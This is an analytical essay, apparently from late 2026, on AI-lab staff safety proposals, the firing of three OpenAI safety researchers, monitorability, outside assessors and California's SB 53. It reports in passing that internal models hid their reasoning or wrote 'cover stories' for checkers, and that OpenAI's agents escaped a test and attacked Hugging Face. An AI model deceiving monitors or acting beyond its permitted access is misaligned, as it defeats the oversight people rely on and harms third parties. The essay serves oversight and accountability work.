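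The fellowship had published its paper on the method, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar, Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), the month before. *Inoculation Prompting* showed that asking a model for bad behaviour in training could make it less likely to behave that way later, while it still learned the intended skill. Alongside the November study, Anthropic said it had started using the method to train Claude.

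Fellows have no say over a training run, so this is good evidence that junior research can change how a company trains its main product. It is weaker evidence that junior researchers can do this without a sponsor. The fellows worked with established Anthropic researchers, including Samuel Marks, and a larger team of the company's own staff tested the method on realistic training tasks. Nobody has said who proposed using it on Claude or who approved the change. Marks may have been only a mentor, or he or somebody above him may have pressed for it.

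Tan, Woodruff, Warncke and colleagues, a separate group, also published a paper on the method at the same time as the fellows, with the same main title. Anthropic might have started using the method without the fellowship, though probably somewhat later.

The method has nearly everything that Shah and Nanda recommend in a safety proposal. It addresses a problem the company already had a commercial reason to solve, needs hardly any extra computing power, takes only a few changed lines of text to implement, and doesn't delay a release. The case shows how far useful technical work can progress when nobody has a reason to object, but it offers little encouragement to a researcher whose proposal would delay a launch.

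### The argument over releasing and training stronger models

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about much larger questions. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people who knew about the debates and reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely.

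Their fears come partly from what the models do in tests. The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. This makes the models harder to monitor, and researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed had made requests about monitorability. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

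Some employees want the companies to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public and use them only internally. A company could still earn money from these models, for example by selling scientific or business products that give customers limited access. Others think the problem currently has no technical solution and want the companies to stop training new models.

In response to the first idea, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

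Anthropic has a good point. An unreleased model can still escape from a test, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face, and a company that keeps its best model for itself can use it to build the next one faster. But this supports the second group of employees, who want to stop training. Neither company said in its published reply whether it has considered stopping, or what evidence would persuade it to. Anthropic's delay shows that it is willing to postpone a training run, although nobody has said who asked for the delay.

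Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and said they feared the companies would put profit first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios article includes no response from executives to that accusation. Anthropic is under clear commercial pressure because it is now a listed company, and its shareholders can sell if a new model is late.

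Mills doesn't give her sources' ranks, and some of the people who described the debates work outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Based on the headcounts behind the "Pacing the Frontier" table, the two companies together employed about 15,000 people in July. Even if all 25 sources were employees, they would be about one in 600. They may have described their colleagues' views accurately, but the number of sources is weak evidence of how many employees agree with them, or of whether any of those employees can affect a release.

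Neither company had announced a decision on either idea when the article appeared on 24 November, so the employees' proposals have been neither adopted nor overruled, unless the companies have answered them privately. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Their testimony might at least establish what they asked for and whom they asked.

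### The record so far

| Proposal or warning | Who made it, and their rank | Who backed it | What the company did | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of existing computing power for the Superalignment team, OpenAI, 2023 | A team led by an alignment researcher and the chief scientist | The chief scientist, until he lost influence | Promised it, then reportedly refused many of the team's requests | Strong on the promise; unnamed sources and one former leader on the refusals |
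| Doubts about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Expert testers; exact rank unknown | Unknown | Overruled them, then withdrew the update within days | Strong: OpenAI admits it, though accounts of the warning differ |
| Inoculation prompting, Anthropic, 2025 | Fellows, alongside company researchers | Staff researchers worked on it; any executive backer unknown | Adopted it in training | Good on its use, which Anthropic reports itself; nothing on who decided |
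| Better monitoring of model tests, OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees of unknown rank | Nobody known | Overruled them | Good: reporters saw the emails, but the lack of new measures rests on the employees' word |
| Concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | Unnamed researchers | The head of safety systems defended the decision publicly | Shelved the release | Strong on the decision; weak on who raised the concerns |
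| Ending public releases or training of stronger models, both companies, November 2026 | Employees of unknown rank | Unknown | Had announced no decision by 24 November | Fair: many sources, all unnamed |

The table leaves out the dispute over Brockman's political donations, which staff won, because a donation isn't a safety measure. None of the six rows shows a junior employee without a sponsor getting a costly safeguard adopted against an executive's wishes, but too many entries in the third column are blank to rule that out.

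The record is also skewed toward OpenAI, which appears in five of the six rows, and includes nothing from Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI may overrule more warnings than its rivals, but it has also had more public failures and more former employees willing to talk, so reporters have had more chances to find out what its staff said beforehand.

### Why nobody can calculate an adoption rate

About half of the staff proposals in the table were rejected. That share can't be used to estimate how often AI developers reject staff proposals overall, because each case became public for a reason connected to its outcome.

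Reporters learn about overruled proposals when somebody is angry or frightened enough to talk to them. An employee whose manager accepted her suggestion has no such motive, and a reporter wouldn't find much of a story in it. Companies publish some successes, but they choose the ones that make them look good and often leave out who had the idea. Most proposals, adopted or not, are too small or technical for anyone outside the company to hear about.

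The result can be misleading. In an invented example, staff at each of two companies make 500 safety proposals in a year. The first company refuses 100 of them, and the second refuses 400.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals refused | 100 | 400 |
| Proposals adopted | 400 | 100 |
| Refusals that become public | 16 (16%) | 16 (4%) |
| Adoptions that become public | 4 (1%) | 4 (4%) |
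| Refusal rate in the public cases | 80% | 80% |
| True refusal rate | 20% | 80% |

Outsiders see 16 refusals and four adoptions at each company, so the two look equally bad. The first company accepts most of its staff's proposals, but its refusals are 16 times as likely to become public as its adoptions. At the second, refusals and adoptions are equally likely to become public, so the known cases are representative. Outsiders can't tell the two companies apart without knowing how likely each kind of case is to become public.

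A company that refuses most proposals can also look receptive to them if confidentiality agreements silence the employees it refused while it advertises every safeguard it adopts. A hundred public cases collected in the same way would be just as misleading as 20, in either direction, and would probably persuade more people.

Hindsight adds a second distortion, because the public record contains the warnings that came true and almost none of the false alarms. This makes executives look more foolish, and their staff more far-sighted, than they were. The emails about monitoring became news because OpenAI's models later attacked another company. If the tests had gone smoothly, the executives' answer would have looked like an ordinary decision to keep to a schedule, and nobody would have told the New York Times about it. Executives at a large developer may well receive dozens of warnings a year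 that come to nothing, and they can't know in advance which ones will matter.

That is a reason not to judge the executives by the attack alone, but it isn't a full defence of them. They could have weighed the drawbacks of closer monitoring against the chance of an accident without knowing that one would happen, and the only reason they are known to have given for their decision was the release date.

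Even a complete list of submitted proposals and their outcomes could mislead, because some proposals matter much more than others. If a company adopts 90 small improvements to its filters and refuses 10 requests to delay a dangerous model, its adoption rate is 90%, but the 10 refusals might account for nearly all of the risk. The list would also omit proposals that staff never made because they expected a refusal.

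Only the companies could supply better figures. Large developers should already be doing part of the counting for the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. A company could publish how many proposals and warnings it received, the ranks of the people who made them, how many had an executive's support and what it decided, without revealing how its models work. It would need to record each one on arrival, before anyone knew whether the warning was right. It would also need to estimate roughly what each proposal would have cost, because it could still improve its figures by logging trivial suggestions.

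## Whether staff who raise concerns keep their jobs

Before raising a concern, an employee has to consider the risk to her job as well as whether the warning will work. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers who had publicly expressed worry about where AI development was heading. They believe the stated reason was a pretext, and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this.

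### What the three worked on

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on monitorability. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argued that a model's written reasoning gives people a rare view of how it makes decisions, and that developers should preserve it. The fullest account of what the three did next is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

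In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking developers not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

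Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak dealt with METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had let in to examine it. Wang was one of the staff behind the idea of "pacing" AI development. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report republished by KJZZ, the three credit her with coining the term, which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter later used.

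None of the three is known to have had power over a training run or a release, so they all count as junior despite their reputations. Balesni may have had a sponsor. According to Financial Express, the three say that board members and executives supported his work, but it is not known who these supporters were or whether anyone of that rank backed Korbak or Wang. If the claim is right, senior support for the project Balesni was running did not save his job.

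### From a leak to three dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

Security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

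The three say they heard different reasons. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to revoke that access when she asked. She says the inbox was mixed in with her own mail on her phone, so she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and that she told the executive at once and shared it with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

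In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said it had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The statement didn't name them. The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once.

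| | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What neither has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside researchers | OpenAI put Korbak on the team working with METR | Whether he and Balesni went beyond what OpenAI allowed | The messages, and the rule OpenAI applied |
| The leak to The Information | OpenAI investigated it before the dismissals | The three deny being the source; OpenAI hasn't publicly said they were | Evidence of who the source was |
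| The executive's email | Wang had access to it | Whether this was a reason for firing her | What else she is supposed to have done |
| The reason for the dismissals | All three had raised safety concerns | Whether those concerns played any part | Who made the decision, and on what evidence |

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy and can protect the people it dismisses. But these three have asked for the details. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't.

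### How talking to METR became suspicious

METR couldn't investigate the Hugging Face attack unless somebody at OpenAI answered its questions. Korbak was the technical point of contact, and he wrote in a post that the Associated Press (2026) quotes that "talking to METR" was therefore his job. The three wrote in their letter that he had talked to the evaluators partly to build trust, and that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the investigation.

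Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, had already disagreed with Korbak about how much METR should see. She wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while he argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. When an employee loses that argument and then talks privately to the investigators, a suspicious manager may think he is giving them what the company refused, though he may just be answering their questions.

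Greenblatt's several roles made the situation more confusing. METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs, which gave Korbak a work reason to message him. He had also written the proposal that Balesni's resembled, which gave Balesni a different reason to talk to him. OpenAI's investigators suspected he was behind the leak. He denies it, and METR has since hired him.

Monitorability is also hard to discuss without touching on secrets, because it depends partly on a model's internal design, which is among the things OpenAI guards most closely. If an outsider proposes ruling out one opaque design and a company researcher suggests ruling out a second, the outsider may guess that her company is trying the second, even though she hasn't shared any code. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. That is a sensible precaution, but the choice of topic can also reveal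 information.

The disappearing messages left less evidence of whether somebody leaked a secret. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had never approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. Its researchers therefore know in advance which subjects to avoid. But the exception might also have stopped Balesni from discussing much of what worried him, since he wanted companies to agree not to use certain architectures.

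### What the letter asked for and what OpenAI has done

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces their three recommendations in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*: that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its most advanced models monitorable, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

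Their recommendations did not include getting their jobs back. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later actions are better evidence of whether it agreed.

OpenAI has done a fair amount on the first recommendation. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside organisations. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment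 tests. Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside evaluators have less access to OpenAI than Sam Altman promised in September, when he said they would get the same level as employees. OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff the assessors speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessing organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

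Apollo's terms give staff some of the clarity that the three had asked for. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees therefore have less need to guess what is allowed, but the arrangement is almost useless to anyone worried about retaliation, because they can't have a serious conversation with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

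OpenAI has promised less on monitorability. In its October statement, the company agreed that preserving it "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" and cited its published research, but it didn't rule out any particular design. If OpenAI waits for the whole industry before committing itself, a single rival could delay the agreement Balesni wanted.

### The dismissals under California law

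California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain staff who report catastrophic risks. The dispute is a useful test of how much protection the law offers if California law governs the three researchers' contracts, which is likely because the company is based in San Francisco.

Each of them would first have to be a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni probably qualify, since they helped to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents. It is less clear whether Wang does. She worked on safety, but a court would look at her duties, which the public accounts describe in less detail than her campaigning.

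Another difficulty is that SB 53 covers reports only if they go to certain public authorities or to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. That excludes the three researchers' warnings to METR, Greenblatt and followers on X. "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the US government, but it described no danger specific to OpenAI, so it would be hard to treat as a protected report. The researchers did send their October letter to OpenAI's directors, but only after being fired.

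The three would be better off relying on what they told people inside the company. According to dpa-AFX's *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026), Korbak says he repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive, and says he kept his managers informed. Some of the people they told probably had the necessary authority.

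However, SB 53 also requires the concern to involve a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general warning that the industry may build opaque models probably wouldn't meet this test. A warning that a particular OpenAI model was already hiding its reasoning while it broke into other companies' systems would be more likely to. The public doesn't know which kind of warning Korbak and Balesni gave. They wouldn't have to meet this test if they had reported a violation of the law, such as a false statement by OpenAI about its safeguards, but they haven't publicly said that they did.

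If one of them cleared these hurdles, he would then have to show that his report more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. The timing would help a little, since OpenAI fired him within weeks or months of the report. Balesni's account of his exit call suggests that OpenAI fired him for talking to outside safety groups, which SB 53 doesn't protect, so he would have to connect the dismissal to what he had said to his managers or the board.

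OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, for legitimate reasons. It would have to produce the written policy, show how he broke it and preferably show that it had fired others for the same thing. Because it publicly promised to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", it would also have to explain why these weren't good-faith mistakes. In Wang's case, it would have to identify an offence other than the email access. But OpenAI might win even if it was wrong about the leak, as long as it honestly believed that the researchers had mishandled secrets and would have fired anyone for that.

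None of this evidence is public, so it is impossible to say who would win. As of early December, there were no reports that any of the three had sued, and it is not known whether they have complained to the National Labor Relations Board. The deadline for doing so is normally six months after the dismissal, which would be about the end of March 2027.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns hacking by the company's agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major developer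 has found.

California's lawsuit could still reveal more about the dismissals. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over its records of the Hugging Face investigation, those records may cover some of Korbak's dealings with METR.

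### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time there. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the team's sponsor, who had lost most of his influence by then.

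In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He received a formal warning for this. He said the leak was a different document, with ideas about future safety measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. He said this was normal at the company, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

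This case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men took a concern to the board, and each shared what he considered a cleaned-up safety document with outsiders. OpenAI may be using its information rules to get rid of critics, or it may enforce those rules more strictly than its safety researchers expect. The resemblance fits both explanations. A better test would be whether OpenAI also fires people who share similar documents but have never criticised it.

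The cases differ in how much the company explained. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done, which he could then repeat in public. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may have affected how it handled the three dismissals in 2026. That is speculation, but it shows why it may be hard to get companies to give reasons. A company that explains a dismissal gives its critics something to attack, and it can avoid this by staying vague, which can let people assume the worst about the employee.

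Senior staff who raise concerns can lose their jobs too. According to KFGO, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". She was not a junior employee, but hers is another case in which the two sides give incompatible reasons.

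### The agreements that silenced former staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

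Altman said he hadn't known that the company could take back earned shares. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* describes a later court statement by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. Markov pointed out that documents with Altman's signature had since emerged, and concluded that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. The statement supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but Markov made it under oath.

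OpenAI withdrew the terms in late May 2024, days after the news site Vox reported them. It told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their earned shares and released them from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. They still had to keep company secrets. Two weeks later, the staff behind the "Right to Warn" letter still complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

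The withdrawal probably made a practical difference in 2026. Wang, Korbak and Balesni criticised OpenAI by name about a week after it fired them. Under the old terms, they might have had to choose between doing that and keeping their shares. But a promise not to punish former staff for criticism doesn't help employees who want to stay.

### Are staff now afraid to speak?

The three researchers think their dismissal has frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that people at OpenAI were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang wrote that the message to everyone still there was "you could be next, without being told why". Mowshowitz observed that people at OpenAI had made no public comment on the dismissals.

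This is plausible but fairly weak evidence. The three have an obvious interest in the claim, and they are passing on what unnamed colleagues told them. Staff may also have kept quiet because they didn't know what had happened, or because they believed the company. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint earlier, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

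However, many employees criticised their companies in September 2026 and apparently kept their jobs. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and several colleagues publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon after he resigned. At OpenAI, 330 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and there are no reports that the company fired anyone for it. Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

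In these examples, people rarely lost their jobs for public criticism alone, at least as far as outsiders heard. Quieter punishments, such as a missed promotion, seldom make the news. Criticism may still have played a part in the three dismissals. A company may put up with a critic for months and then be less forgiving when it catches her breaking a rule.

All three were outspoken about safety, which most of OpenAI's staff are not, but an honest investigation could easily have ended with the same kind of people. The company was investigating contacts with an outside safety researcher, and the people with such contacts would mostly be safety researchers.

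The September posts are even weaker evidence about fear after the dismissals, because they came first. It would be useful to compare how many OpenAI employees criticised the company under their own names in September and in November, but nobody has published those counts. Some employees did keep talking, and told Axios in November about the arguments over unreleased models. They spoke anonymously, but employees often do that with reporters, and almost a quarter of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, before the dismissals, had also hidden their names.

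Fear may discourage staff from talking to outside researchers more than it discourages them from posting online. Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to their dealings with outsiders, and neither says that it mentioned their posts. A cautious colleague might therefore keep warning about extinction on X but not answer an assessor's question. That would be a serious loss, because Von Arx says employees help outside researchers see what they have missed.
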